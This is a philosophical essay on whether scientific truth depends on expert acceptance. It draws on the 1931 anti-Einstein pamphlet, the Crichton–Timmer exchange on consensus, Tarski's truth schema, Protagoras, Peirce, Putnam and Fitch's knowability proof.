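# Scientific Consensus, Lone Dissent, and Whether Truth Depends on Acceptance

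## What it means for a claim to be true, supported, accepted and agreed on

A scientific consensus is the acceptance of a claim by nearly all the relevant experts. Acceptance here means more than private belief, because a community that accepts a claim treats it as settled and builds further work on it. Chemists, for example, design drugs on the assumption that atoms exist and no longer run experiments to find out whether they do. Most of what a layperson knows about atoms, galaxies or infections comes from experts who agree with one another, and so does most of what an expert knows outside a narrow specialism.

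Experts have also agreed on false claims. Biologists for decades put the number of human chromosomes at 48 (it is 46), and physicians blamed stomach ulcers on stress and diet until two colleagues attributed them to a bacterium. Cases like these feed a long-running dispute about whether the truth of a claim depends in any way on who accepts it and, if it doesn't, why anyone should care how many scientists agree.

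### Four questions about one claim

Much of the dispute comes from confusing four questions about any claim: whether it is true, whether the evidence supports it, whether the community accepts it, and how many people accept it.

Suppose eight friends are at dinner, and seven of them believe the claim that the last train home leaves at 11:40. They have a decent reason, because one of them photographed the platform timetable last week, and they turn down a lift because they expect to catch that train. But the railway changed its timetable on Sunday, and the last train now leaves at 11:10. The claim is false, even though the group's evidence supports it, the group has accepted it and nearly everyone agrees on it.

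The eighth friend correctly thinks the train leaves at 11:10. If she is confusing this line with another one, her belief is true only by luck, because nothing she knows supports it. If she read the new notice at the station on her way in, her belief is both true and well supported. The other seven friends outvote her in either case, but their vote doesn't change when the train leaves.

A group can also accept a claim that most of its members don't believe, though this is easier to miss. Suppose five of the eight friends privately doubt the claim about the 11:40 train but keep quiet because the friend who booked the table seems so sure. The group still orders dessert, treating the claim as settled. A scientific field can be in much the same position with a claim that everybody builds on but few have examined. This is one reason a survey of researchers' opinions and a study of what they rely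 on might give different results.

The four questions also differ in kind. A claim is true if things are as it describes them, and the claim about the train is either true or not. Support comes in degrees and depends on the body of evidence. The photograph alone supports 11:40, but the photograph and the new notice together support 11:10. Acceptance is relative to a group and a time, and a group that accepts a claim can later stop accepting it.

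Dissent is a qualified person's public rejection of a consensus claim, with reasons. The eighth friend dissents if she tells the others they are wrong and mentions the notice, but not if she just goes home early. Anyone at the dinner table is qualified to dissent, but a science has entry requirements, and who meets them will matter later. Replication is a new test of an earlier claim, whose outcome counts for or against it. Walking to the station to look at the board would be a replication. Passing the same photograph round the table again could catch a misreading, but not a change of timetable. Scientists replicate less than their reputation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002), independent researchers repeat only some results, and scientists take many others on trust, including reports that a replication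 failed.

### A hundred authors against one

In 1931 the Leipzig publisher Voigtländer released a pamphlet called *Hundert Autoren gegen Einstein* ("A Hundred Authors Against Einstein"). It attacked relativity, above all the special theory, Albert Einstein's 1905 account of space, time and motion. In that theory, the speed of light is the same for every observer, and two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two events happened at the same time.

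By the definition above, rather few of the people named in *100 Authors against Einstein* were dissenters. The astrophysicist Manfred Cuntz (2020) counted 28 contributors and a list of 93 further opponents, 121 people in all. Some of the people on the list had opposed Einstein's theory only for a time. Of the 28 contributions, 22 objected to the idea of space-time, 15 to the constant speed of light and 10 to the relativity of simultaneity, with a good deal of overlap. Six rejected the theory mostly or entirely on philosophical or religious grounds, or by quibbling over words. The physicist and historian Hubert Goenner found only one physicist and three mathematicians among the authors. The physicist, Karl Strehl, complained that Einstein's variable metric of space and time "is not my taste", as Cuntz quotes him.

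They also agreed on little except their opponent. Jeroen van Dongen (2011), in *On Einstein's Opponents, and Other Crackpots*, reviews Milena Wazeck's history of the 1920s movement against relativity, whose members held views ranging from mechanical pictures of the world to occultism. They put these differences aside because they thought a united opposition would look more credible. In 1921 some of them founded an "Academy of Nations", with an international board, prizes and honorary degrees. One of its organisers, the engineer Arvid Reuterdahl of St. Paul, Minnesota, later accused Einstein of plagiarism in his contribution to the 1931 pamphlet. When a hundred people reject a theory for incompatible reasons, counting them together hides the fact that they do not support a single rival theory.

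Reviewers at the time were unkind to the pamphlet. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called it "a magnificent collection of naive errors" in a review included in the selection of his writings edited by Reichenbach and Cohen (1978). *Review of "100 authors against Einstein"* (von Brunn, 1931, reprinted 1996) was also harsh on some of Einstein's admirers. Von Brunn recalled that over-zealous enthusiasts had treated every criticism of relativity as stupidity or malice, and he was grateful that better-informed supporters had stopped attempts to let popular opinion decide between theories. It seems that some of Einstein's supporters, like his opponents, had wanted to settle the question by popular opinion.

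Einstein's famous reply to the pamphlet was reportedly that if he were wrong, one author would have been enough. The evidence that he said this is weak. Cuntz found no primary source, only Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time*, published in 1988, 57 years after the pamphlet and 33 years after Einstein's death. A note at the Internet Archive quotes the reference collection *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein*, which leads back to the same book. An earlier record may exist, and the remark sounds like him, but for now it is best treated as a reported saying.

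The logic is sound, whoever said it. One valid refutation is enough to disprove a theory, however many invalid ones fail to. But the remark gives readers who can't follow the physics no way to tell whether a refutation is valid.

Most theoretical physicists and mathematicians had accepted special relativity by about 1911, so by 1931 Einstein had both the evidence and the support of most of the people best placed to judge. The story is usually told as one man against the many, which gets the situation in physics backwards. The 1931 pamphlet against Einstein is therefore a weaker objection to counting experts than it looks, because those who count experts can reply that the pamphlet's editors counted the wrong people.

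A similar saying is attributed to Galileo in two versions, one better sourced than the other. In the popular version, "the authority of a thousand" is worth less in science than "the humble reasoning of a single individual". MacTutor, a history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, quotes this version second-hand from François Arago's *Eulogy of Galileo*, which it dates to 1874, more than two centuries after Galileo died. The other version sets the opinions of thousands against "one tiny spark of reason in an individual man". Discover's *Yes, Galileo Actually Said That* includes it among his genuine remarks. Quotewise, a quotation site, prints an Italian text for it, and collections usually trace it to his third letter on sunspots, of 1612. The popular version is probably a loose rendering of that sentence.

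The popular version also omits the second half of the Italian sentence. There Galileo argues that earlier writers lose their authority in light of the new observations, because they would have judged differently had they seen what he and his contemporaries had seen. In his argument, the one prevails over the thousand because he has evidence they lacked.

### Only one investigator who happens to be right

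In *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at the California Institute of Technology, the novelist Michael Crichton (2003) attacked the whole practice of citing consensus. He was provoked by a 1980s exchange about "nuclear winter", the prediction that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would chill the planet. Someone had reminded the biologist Paul Ehrlich that scientists once expected nothing to grow at Hiroshima for 75 years, yet melons grew there the next year. In Crichton's account, Ehrlich answered that individual scientists are always making absurd statements, but that he and his colleagues were presenting the consensus of a very large group.

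Crichton thought this was no answer. He said that consensus is the business of politics, and that science "requires only one investigator who happens to be right", meaning someone whose results other people can verify against the real world. He listed cases in which the majority had been wrong, including pellagra, a disease that was killing tens of thousands of mostly poor Americans in the early twentieth century. The experts were looking for a germ. Joseph Goldberger, whom the US government had asked to find the cause, concluded that it was diet and showed that diet alone could bring on the disease. To rule out infection, he injected himself with a patient's blood, and he and other volunteers swallowed capsules containing scabs from pellagra rashes. None of them fell ill. According to Crichton, the majority went on disagreeing for years.

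Michael Crichton argued that people cite consensus only where the science is shaky, since nobody says that the consensus of scientists supports E = mc². But people tend to cite expert agreement when someone publicly disputes a claim, which can happen whether or not the evidence for it is solid. Einstein, who derived that equation, was himself the target of a 1931 book that listed 121 names against him.

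John Timmer, senior science editor at the news site Ars Technica, later wrote a reply. *Scientific consensus has gotten a bad reputation*, a post from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS), quotes it at length. Timmer grants that reproducible results matter, but he thinks Crichton missed that somebody must decide whether the results are significant, and that the lone investigator still has to convince everyone else. Both depend on what the scientific community will accept as evidence.

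He gives a statistical example. Biologists will often accept a finding that lies two standard deviations away from random noise (a standard deviation measures how widely chance results usually scatter), while physicists ask for five. If only chance is at work and the scatter follows the usual bell curve, a result at least two standard deviations out turns up about once in 22 tries, and one at least five out about once in 1.7 million. A result at three would pass in many biology journals, but particle physicists would call it a hint. Each community chooses its own threshold, presumably based on how often its members have been fooled before and how serious a mistake would be.

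Timmer also argues that a consensus contributes to its own correction, because it steers researchers towards the open questions, where contrary data are most likely to appear. He admits that scientists ignored Gregor Mendel's work on heredity and ridiculed Alfred Wegener's on drifting continents, but he regards such cases as exceptions. Neither his two examples nor Crichton's longer list can show how common such cases are, because both men chose their cases for their outcomes.

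### What makes a claim true, and what entitles anyone to accept it

Crichton and Timmer hardly contradict each other on their central point. Crichton's investigator "happens to be right", and being right is a relation between a claim and the world. Timmer asks how other people could come to know that the investigator is right. One can hold both that pellagra came from poor diet before anybody suspected it and that a physician in 1915 needed some reason to believe Goldberger rather than his opponents. The pellagra story shows why Timmer's question matters. Goldberger had the right answer and the experiments to back it, but by Crichton's own account, the epidemic continued because those in a position to act on his answer hadn't accepted it.

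What makes a claim true is a different question from what entitles a person or a community to accept it. The second question would be hard even if the first had an obvious answer, because people can compare a claim with the world only through evidence, and most of that evidence is held by others. The philosopher John Hardwig, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, pointed to large experiments in particle physics, where each specialist supplies a piece that the others cannot check and no single participant fully understands the evidence for the result. It is hard to say who Crichton's one investigator would be in such an experiment.

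Three models of consensus compete to answer the question about entitlement.

On the *counting model*, or democratic view, a consensus gets its weight from the number or share of experts who agree. An outsider has more reason to accept a claim when 97 out of 100 experts agree than when 60 do, and can see this without following the arguments.

On the *evidential model*, the strength of the case for a claim depends only on the evidence and arguments, not on how many people accept it. If the number of believers doubles while the evidence stays the same, the case is no stronger.

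On the *critical model*, a consensus deserves trust when it has survived open criticism from people with different assumptions. Agreement deserves much less trust, even in a large group, if the group has never had to answer a serious opponent.

The word "consensus" can mean any of these, so people often misunderstand one another when they use it. Alden Griffith (2011) complained that Crichton never defines it. Chuck Dinerstein (2025), in *'Scientific Consensus'*, reports that Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, would rather replace the word with "convergence", because scientists settle questions by accumulating results across studies and disciplines, not by voting. This is the evidential model under a different name. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *Consilience, convergence, and consensus*, doubts that the new word helps. Researchers in one field tend to share advisers, funding agencies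 and reviewers, and to frame and test their questions in the same ways, so their results may converge partly for those reasons. His worry is close to the one behind the critical model.

None of the three models is a theory of truth. Someone who trusts a count of experts can still think that the experts would all be wrong if the world were different. Some philosophers tie truth more closely to agreement. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American founder of pragmatism, wrote in 1878 that by truth we mean the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways to read him. Either truth consists in the agreement of inquirers, or reality eventually brings inquirers to agree.

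## The view that truth does not depend on acceptance

According to common sense, whether people accept a claim makes no difference to whether it is true. In Aristotle's version, a person speaks truly in saying of what is that it is, and of what is not that it is not. If reality eventually brings inquirers to agree, as one reading of Peirce has it, then the claim they agree on was true before they agreed.

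### Snow is white

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, thought Aristotle had the right idea and wanted to state it exactly. He started from an example:

"Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

The quotation marks on the left form a name for the sentence, so the left-hand side is about a piece of English, while the right-hand side uses the same sentence to talk about snow. Tarski's general schema is "X is true if, and only if, p", where p stands for any sentence of the language and X for that sentence's name. He used the schema as a test for definitions of truth, not as a definition itself. A definition passes if it implies every instance of the schema.

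Nobody's opinion comes into the right-hand side. To find out whether the condition holds, one looks at snow. See what happens when someone adds a theory on which acceptance makes claims true:

1. "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. (Tarski's schema)
2. "Snow is white" is true if and only if the community accepts that snow is white. (the acceptance theory)
3. So snow is white if and only if the community accepts that snow is white.

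Line 3 no longer contains the word "true" and is a claim about snow and people. It implies that the community is both infallible, since whatever it accepts is so, and omniscient, since it accepts whatever is so. The same steps work for any sentence, so human cells would contain 46 chromosomes if and only if biologists accepted that they did. Anyone who thinks the cells already had 46 when textbooks gave the number as 48 has to reject line 1 or line 2.

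Rejecting line 1 means allowing that "snow is white" might be true even though snow isn't white, which few people would do. Tarski had heard of a survey in which only 15% of respondents said that to them "true" meant "agreeing with reality", while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

A determined opponent can accept line 3, since the schema doesn't rule it out. Tarski himself called his conception neutral between realists and idealists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006), it is equally available to modern anti-realists, who explain truth in terms of what people could verify or justify. So the schema alone doesn't refute the acceptance theory. It does show that the theory, which sounded like a subtle remark about the word "true", is a claim about snow and chromosomes.

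"True" and "accepted" also combine differently with "not". If it isn't true that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, then it is true that the number isn't even. But astronomers accept neither that the number is even nor that it isn't. Crispin Wright made a similar argument in 1992 about warranted assertion, meaning assertion on good enough grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) describes the replies. Two of his critics, Hartry Field and Paul Horwich, agreed that truth is a standard beyond warrant and disputed only what he inferred from this. There is a gap between truth and support even in mathematics, where the standards of support are as strict as anywhere. Tarski reported that in all but the most elementary formal theories, every provable sentence is true but some true sentences are not provable.

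Acceptance can affect whether a sentence is true in one way, by affecting what its words mean. The truth of "snow is white" depends partly on how English speakers use those words. If they all began to use "white" for the colour of grass, the sentence would be false, though snow would look the same as before. Usage determines which claim a sentence expresses, but not whether that claim is true.

### With or without a theory of facts

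Philosophers disagree about whether there is more to say about truth than Tarski's schema. Correspondence theorists think there is, because they hold that a belief is true when it corresponds to a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the belief that the singer Samuel Ramey sings. If the belief is true, the world contains a fact made up of Ramey and the property of singing, and the parts of the belief match the parts of the fact. Nobody has given a generally accepted explanation of this matching. Negative claims are especially difficult, because it is unclear whether there is a fact of Ramey's not dancing.

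Deflationists think there is no such relation to explain. They hold that calling it true that snow is white is just saying that snow is white, and that the word "true" is useful mainly in generalisations such as "everything Smith says is true". They deny that truths share an underlying nature. "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" is true because of Venezuelan political history, "the earth revolves around the sun" is true because of the physics of the solar system, and deflationists think there is nothing further to explain about why either is true.

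Neither the correspondence theory nor deflationism makes truth depend on acceptance. On the correspondence theory, the belief that Ramey is singing is true if it corresponds to a fact, whatever the audience thinks. Deflationism rules out acceptance more directly, because it denies that truths share any underlying nature, and being accepted by the community would be one. Horwich, a leading deflationist, also grants that a true proposition is true because something in the world is a certain way. Critics doubt that his theory allows him to say "because". If "it is true that snow is white" amounts to "snow is white", his explanation seems to become "snow is white because snow is white". Deflationists can answer that swapping equivalent phrases sometimes ruins an explanation, but neither side claims that snow is white because people think so.

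However, Kirkham (1998) points out in *The common essence of correspondence theories* that a philosopher can hold both that truth is correspondence to facts and that the facts depend on minds, as J. M. E. McTaggart did. So anyone who argues that truth is independent of acceptance still needs a reason to think that facts about chromosomes, for example, don't themselves consist in what people accept.

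### The argument from error

Scientists sometimes discover that a claim they accepted was mistaken, which is a reason to think that truth does not depend on acceptance. If acceptance made claims true, humans would have had 48 chromosomes during the decades when biologists accepted that number, and anyone who counted 46 under a microscope would have been wrong. The true number would have become 46 once enough colleagues agreed. The community would never have been mistaken, so nobody would have discovered a mistake. It's also hard to see why the colleagues should have changed their minds, since the dissenter's evidence was that the cells contained 46 chromosomes, and on this theory they didn't until most people agreed.

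The theory that truth is acceptance also fails to make sense of an ordinary question. A biologist who asks, "We all accept that humans have 48 chromosomes, but is it true?" is asking an intelligible question, and many corrections begin that way. If truth were acceptance, the biologist would only be asking whether a claim everyone accepts is accepted.

One reply is that 48 was true for the earlier biologists and 46 is true for the later ones. This avoids the contradiction, but it also implies that the later biologists did not correct the earlier ones, since the two groups never disagreed. Another reply, close to Peirce's, identifies truth with what inquirers would accept in the end. On this view today's community can be wrong, so the argument from error doesn't refute it. The argument does work against theories that identify truth with acceptance by actual communities, which is the kind of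 acceptance a survey or a vote measures.

### Protagoras refuted by his own opponents

The "true for them" reply goes back at least to Protagoras, a Greek teacher of the fifth century BC, who held that what seems true to each person is true for that person. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates illustrates this with a wind that feels cold to one person and not to another. On Protagoras's view, the wind is cold for the first person and not for the second, and there is no further question of whether the wind itself is cold.

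That is quite attractive for winds. But Protagoras meant it for beliefs of every kind, so Socrates applies it to beliefs about Protagoras. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most people think that other people sometimes hold false beliefs. In an illness or a storm at sea, they look for someone who knows better.
2. If they are right about this, there are false beliefs. If they are wrong, their own belief is a false one. So there are false beliefs either way.
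3. Most people therefore reject the doctrine that every belief is true.
4. Protagoras has to grant that their belief is true, because he thinks every belief is.
5. What they believe is that his doctrine is false. So he has to grant that it is false.
6. His opponents don't grant that they are mistaken, and he has to allow that they are right about that as well. The doctrine ends up true for nobody, Protagoras included.

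Socrates also says that if more people reject the doctrine than accept it, then it is more false than true, in the same proportion. This is a fair consequence for anyone who makes truth depend on how many people accept a claim, though it reads like mockery.

Erginel (2009) calls self-refutation still the primary criticism of relativism about truth, and scholars still argue over whether Plato's version works. The standard complaint is that Plato "carelessly" drops the words "true for so-and-so". *Reading the περιτροπή*, by Chappell, quotes this complaint from David Bostock. With those words restored, step 4 shows only that it is true *for the opponents* that the doctrine is false, and the doctrine can still be true for Protagoras. To get from "true for them" to plain "true", Plato has to assume that plain truth exists, which Protagoras denies, so the argument begs the question.

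Myles Burnyeat proposed a repair in 1976. On his reading, Protagoras is making a claim about everyone, not just reporting how things seem to himself. According to the doctrine, each person lives in a private world where whatever seems so to that person is so. But if it seems to an opponent that he does *not* live in such a world, then by the doctrine he doesn't. The doctrine therefore fails for every such opponent, and that is nearly everybody it was supposed to cover.

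Chappell criticises both readings because Protagoras could add the qualifier again and say that it is true for his opponents that they don't live in private worlds, but true for him that they do. He would then be describing only how things are for Protagoras, and no one else would have a reason to care. According to *Refutation and Relativism in Theaetetus 161-171*, Plato's case lies in this inability of the relativist to defend his theory against people who try to refute it. Logic alone may not prove much more against relativism.

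A few pages later, Plato gives a less famous argument that is harder to answer. A patient expects to have a fever the next day, and his doctor expects that he won't. The next day, the patient feels fine. Adding "for him" doesn't help, because both the failed prediction and the experience that contradicts it are his. Protagoras could reply that the prediction was true for the patient when he made it and false for him the next day, but then no prediction is ever wrong and no one has a reason to pay a doctor or a teacher. Protagoras himself charged for lessons because he claimed to know what would benefit his pupils. The argument also applies to communities, whose own observations can contradict a prediction they accepted.

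### Who wrote *Hamlet*, and who accepts the theory

The American pragmatist William James thought that ideas become true insofar as they help us into satisfactory relations with the rest of our experience. Bertrand Russell objected to this view for half a century. In *William James’s Conception of Truth* (1908), a review of James's *Pragmatism*, Russell remarked that it is easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether believing so has good effects. The effects of a belief are also a matter of fact, so James needs ordinary facts before he can apply his test.

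Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, gives a cleaner example. Either Shakespeare or Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, and which of them did is "totally independent of what anybody now living may think". As Russell saw it, pragmatists judge a belief true by its effects, whereas he judged an empirical belief true by its causes.

IAI's *Russell vs American philosophers and the attack on truth* defends James. It calls Russell's target a caricature, because James's useful beliefs must hold up in a world that resists us. That is fair, and it means that James doesn't count wishful thinking as truth. But the authorship of *Hamlet* is still an awkward case for him. If every document that could bear on it burned tomorrow, the belief that Bacon wrote the play might never again conflict with anyone's experience. Russell would say that the belief was just as true or false as before.

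In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian attacks later opponents of this view, who claimed that social groups make the facts. John Searle's review in The New York Review of Books quotes his definition of a socially constructed fact as one that, necessarily, could only have come about through the contingent actions of a social group. The Atlas Society repeats one of his examples, Bruno Latour's claim that Ramses II could not have died of tuberculosis because nobody discovered the bacillus until 1882. Boghossian separates such claims from the harmless one that the descriptions a group uses depend on its needs and interests. People often confuse the two, as Harvey Siegel explains in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Farmers may measure a field in hectares or in days of ploughing, but it doesn't follow that they create the field's size by choosing a unit.

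Boghossian's core argument is against Richard Rorty's more careful version, on which "the dog is alive" is short for "according to a theory we accept, the dog is alive". Philosophy Now's *Fear Of Knowledge by Paul Boghossian* describes a dilemma about the fact that we accept the theory. If that fact is not itself relative to a theory, Rorty must explain why facts about our opinions can hold independently of any theory when facts about dogs can't. If it is relative, then the full claim is that according to a theory we accept, there is a theory we accept, according to which the dog is alive. The same question then arises about our acceptance of the new theory, and so on without end.

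Some endless series are harmless. If the dog is alive, then it's true that it is, and true that it's true, forever. That series starts from the dog, and each later step rests on the one before. In Rorty's series each step rests on the next, so nothing ever supports the first. But this argument shows only that some facts hold whether or not anyone accepts a theory on which they hold. It doesn't show that chromosome counts are among them, so for those we need the argument from error. Boghossian didn't think the traditional self-refutation argument was decisive, partly because relativists tend to regard it as a logical trick.

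### Money, borders and other things that exist by agreement

Some facts do hold because people accept them. Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, calls these institutional facts, and his examples include money, property, marriages and governments. He contrasts them with brute facts, such as the fact that there is snow near the top of Everest or that a hydrogen atom has one electron. People need language and a unit of length to *state* that the sun is 93 million miles away, but it would be just as far away without either.

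Institutional facts come from rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, bills from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing count as money in the United States. Nothing in the chemistry of the paper makes them money, and if everyone permanently stopped treating them as money, they would stop being money. Whether the note in someone's pocket is a five-dollar bill is still an objective matter, and a person can be wrong about it, for instance if the note is a forgery. But it seems impossible for the whole country to be wrong in treating dollar bills as money, so the argument from error does not work here.

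Tarski's schema still holds, so "this note is money" is true if and only if this note is money, but people's acceptance is part of the fact that the right-hand side describes. It also matters whose acceptance it is. A train timetable is an institutional fact that the railway can change by decision but seven friends at dinner can't.

In *The Construction of Social Reality: An Exchange* (Smith and Searle, 2003), Barry Smith illustrates the distinction with the existence of the planet Earth, which is a brute fact, and the existence of Utah, which is an institutional one. Calling the Earth a *planet* relies on a definition, however, and people can vote on definitions. Crystallographers have redefined "crystal", and Tarski joked that he wouldn't feel hurt if a world congress voted to give the word "true" to a rival conception and call his own "frue".

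### The vote on Pluto

On 24 August 2006, at the end of a meeting in Prague, members of the International Astronomical Union voted on what a planet is. The union's president had praised its rules for proposing resolutions as "an open democratic process" (IAU, 2006). A draft definition proposed earlier that month would have given the solar system 12 planets, including Pluto, its companion Charon and the asteroid Ceres. The definition that passed gave it eight. Under that definition, a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. A body that meets the first two conditions but not the third, and isn't a satellite, is a "dwarf planet".

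The IAU (2006) published these results the same day:

| Resolution | Result |
|---|---|
| 5A: definition of "planet" | passed by "a great majority", not counted |
| 5B: insert "classical" before "planet" | failed, with 91 in favour and many more against |
| 6A: Pluto as a dwarf planet and prototype of a new category | passed, 237 to 157, with 17 abstentions |
| 6B: "Plutonian objects" as the category's name | failed, 183 to 186 |

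More than 2,500 astronomers took part in the meeting, and 411 of them, about one in six, voted or abstained on Pluto. That turnout would make for a weak poll of expert opinion, but it was enough to define a word, just as a parliament can pass a law with few members present. The union claimed to be settling only its own usage.

The vote had no effect on Pluto, which still takes about 248 years to circle the Sun and has less than a fifth of the Moon's mass. Nor could it decide whether Pluto is round or has cleared its neighbourhood. Astronomers have to find that out by observation, and under the new definition the answers determine how Pluto is classified. Resolution 6A made Pluto the prototype of a new category, which the voters were entitled to do, but it also stated that Pluto is a dwarf planet "by the above definition". Once Resolution 5A had passed, that statement followed from the definition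 and Pluto's physical circumstances, and it would have followed even if the 157 who voted against 6A had won.

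## The views that tie truth to agreement

Philosophers who tie truth to agreement usually mean the agreement that inquirers would reach with enough time, evidence and open discussion. Today's experts can be wrong by that standard, so the argument from error doesn't count against their view. Hardly any philosopher has thought that astronomers could change Pluto's mass by voting on it. Some historians and sociologists of science have made the bolder claim that actual scientific communities construct the facts they report.

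### The opinion that inquiry would reach

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear*, Peirce based his account of truth on a rule that we should explain any idea by the practical effects we think its object has. Calling a diamond hard, for example, means that many other things won't scratch it. Peirce accepted the definition of the real as whatever has its characteristics independently of what anyone thinks they are, but he thought this left the idea obscure. Applying his rule, he concluded that real things affect us by causing beliefs, and that the true beliefs are the ones on which investigators converge.

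Peirce's example was the speed of light. One investigator measures it from the transits of Venus and the aberration of the stars, another from the oppositions of Mars and the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by laboratory methods. Their results differ at first but move closer together as each improves their method. Peirce thought all scientific research was like this, and he called the opinion it ends in "fated", meaning only that it is sure to come.

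Peirce saw an obvious objection. If the real is independent of what anyone thinks, how can it depend on what people will think in the end? He replied that it is independent of what you, I or any finite number of people think, but not of thought in general. Human perversity might delay agreement indefinitely, or even lead everyone to accept an arbitrary claim for as long as the human race lasts. On his view, even that consensus wouldn't make the claim true, and if another species took up the inquiry after us, it would reach the true opinion instead.

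It is less clear whether the final agreement makes a claim true or only reveals that it is. Peirce wrote in 1878 that investigation carries people to one conclusion "by a force outside of themselves", which suggests that reality produces the agreement. But *Truth as Sort of Epistemic* (Wright 2000) quotes a later passage where Peirce says that truth is independent of individual opinions because it is the "predestined result" of sufficient inquiry. In that passage, the agreement seems to make the claim true.

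### Habermas, Putnam and Wright

In a 1973 essay, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that someone who calls a statement true is claiming that it could win the agreement of everyone who discussed it under ideal conditions. Everyone would have an equal chance to speak and to challenge any claim, and only the better argument would persuade anyone. Agreement among people who are afraid of a professor, or of losing a grant, wouldn't count.

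Even a fair discussion can end in agreement on something false. The friends at dinner could debate the time of the last train fairly and still agree on 11:40 if the old photograph was their only evidence. Habermas would have to require that participants have all the relevant evidence, which would make his account look much like Peirce's. By the late 1990s he had given up defining truth this way, though he still thought that people justify claims to truth through discussion.

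The American philosopher Hilary Putnam distinguished truth from justification. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he pointed out that people 3,000 years ago were probably justified in thinking the Earth was flat. If justification were the same as truth, the Earth would have changed shape since then. He proposed that truth is "an idealization of rational acceptability", as Wright quotes him, meaning that a statement is true if it would be justified under ideal conditions for finding out.

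Many readers took Putnam's view to be the same as Peirce's, though Wright thinks they should never have been confident of that. Putnam later explained that he hadn't meant a single final state in which science is complete. The ideal conditions for judging whether there is a chair in his study are being in the study with the light on and nothing wrong with his eyes. This makes the ideal much less mysterious. It also helps with a difficulty Alvin Plantinga raised in 1982. The statement that nobody is ever in ideal conditions for judging anything may well be true, but people in ideal conditions could hardly be justified in believing it.

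Putnam abandoned the theory in the 1990s. One of his examples was the statement that there is no intelligent life anywhere else in the universe. This might be true, but no observer could ever check the whole universe. Putnam came to think that we understand what it would mean for the statement to be true without supposing that anyone could justify it.

Crispin Wright's own proposal, superassertibility, doesn't require an ideal state. A claim is superassertible if somebody has or could get good grounds for it that would survive any further scrutiny and any improvement in our information. The photographed timetable is good grounds for 11:40, but those grounds no longer hold once somebody reads the new notice. Superassertibility might be all there is to truth about what is funny, since a joke that kept seeming funny however much we learned would be funny. But Wright doesn't say this of every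 subject, and on others a claim may be true even if no evidence we could have would establish it.

All four philosophers accept that everyone now alive could believe a false claim, so none of their views supports the argument that a theory is true because 97% of today's experts accept it.

### The coins in Peirce's purse

Peirce anticipated the problem of lost facts, such as forgotten details of history, the lost books of the ancients and flowers that bloom where nobody sees them. He answered that we have no right to assume that any meaningful question would stay unsettled if inquiry went on for a million or a billion years. He pointed out that a few years earlier nobody would have expected to learn what the stars are made of.

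Astronomers could analyse starlight because it was still arriving when they learned how, but many facts leave no such evidence behind. In the same essay, Peirce mentions taking out his purse on a horse-drawn tram and finding a five-cent nickel and five coppers. Suppose he also had some coppers in his purse on his thirtieth birthday and nobody counted them. The number was either odd or even, but those coins have since gone through thousands of hands, and a billion years of research might not tell us which.

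Peirce's other answer is worse. He imagined a diamond that forms inside a cushion of soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it, and he said it would not be false to call it soft. He thought that claims about gems at the bottom of the sea are likewise more about how we arrange our language than about what our ideas mean. On this view, "odd" and "even" would describe the coins in the purse equally well. By 1905 he had changed his mind and said the diamond was hard, because it would have resisted scratching if anyone had tried.

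The same repair works for the purse, up to a point. The number of coins was odd if someone who opened the purse and counted carefully would have got an odd number. But that person would surely have got an odd number because there was an odd number of coins to count. The repaired account may give the right answer in every such case and still get the dependence the wrong way round, since the agreement of possible counters depends on the coins.

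In *Truth and the End of Inquiry* (1991), the Canadian philosopher Cheryl Misak avoids the problem by reading Peirce as describing what people commit themselves to when they assert or investigate something, rather than as defining truth. Someone who asserts that the number was odd expects that belief to stand up to any further evidence and argument, and someone who investigates a question hopes that it has an answer they can find. Investigators can hope this about each question they work on without claiming that every question has a discoverable answer, so lost facts are not counterexamples. This seems to me the most defensible version of Peirce, but it gives up the idea that agreement makes claims true.

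### Fitch's proof

In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published a short logical argument against the claim that every truth is knowable. He had learned of it in 1945 from an anonymous referee, whom scholars identified 60 years later as Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) lists Peirce and Putnam among those whose theories are arguably vulnerable to it.

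In the proof, "Kp" means that someone at some time knows that p, and "◇" means "it is possible that".

1. Suppose every truth is knowable. Whatever p may be, if p, then ◇Kp.
2. Suppose also that there is a truth nobody ever knows, such as the one about the coppers. Call it p. Then: p and not-Kp.
3. Line 2 is itself a truth, so by line 1 it is knowable: ◇K(p and not-Kp).
4. Now imagine that someone does know it: K(p and not-Kp).
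5. A person who knows that two things are both so knows each of them: Kp, and K(not-Kp).
6. People can know only what is true, so the second half of line 5 gives not-Kp.
7. But line 5 also gives Kp, which is a contradiction. So line 4 is false, and nobody knows that p and not-Kp.
8. Lines 4 to 7 relied only on logic and the meaning of "know", so this holds in every possible situation: not-◇K(p and not-Kp).
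9. Line 8 contradicts line 3. So if every truth is knowable, line 2 must be false, and there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
10. Therefore, for every truth, someone at some time knows it: if p, then Kp.

Nobody can know that the sentence "there was an odd number of coppers, and nobody ever knows it" is true, because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

Line 10 is absurd, so most philosophers conclude that line 1 is false. Timothy Williamson has said that the result is an embarrassment to theories that tie truth to what we can know, but not a paradox for anyone else. Replacing knowledge with justification doesn't help much, because similar proofs work with "someone rationally believes that p".

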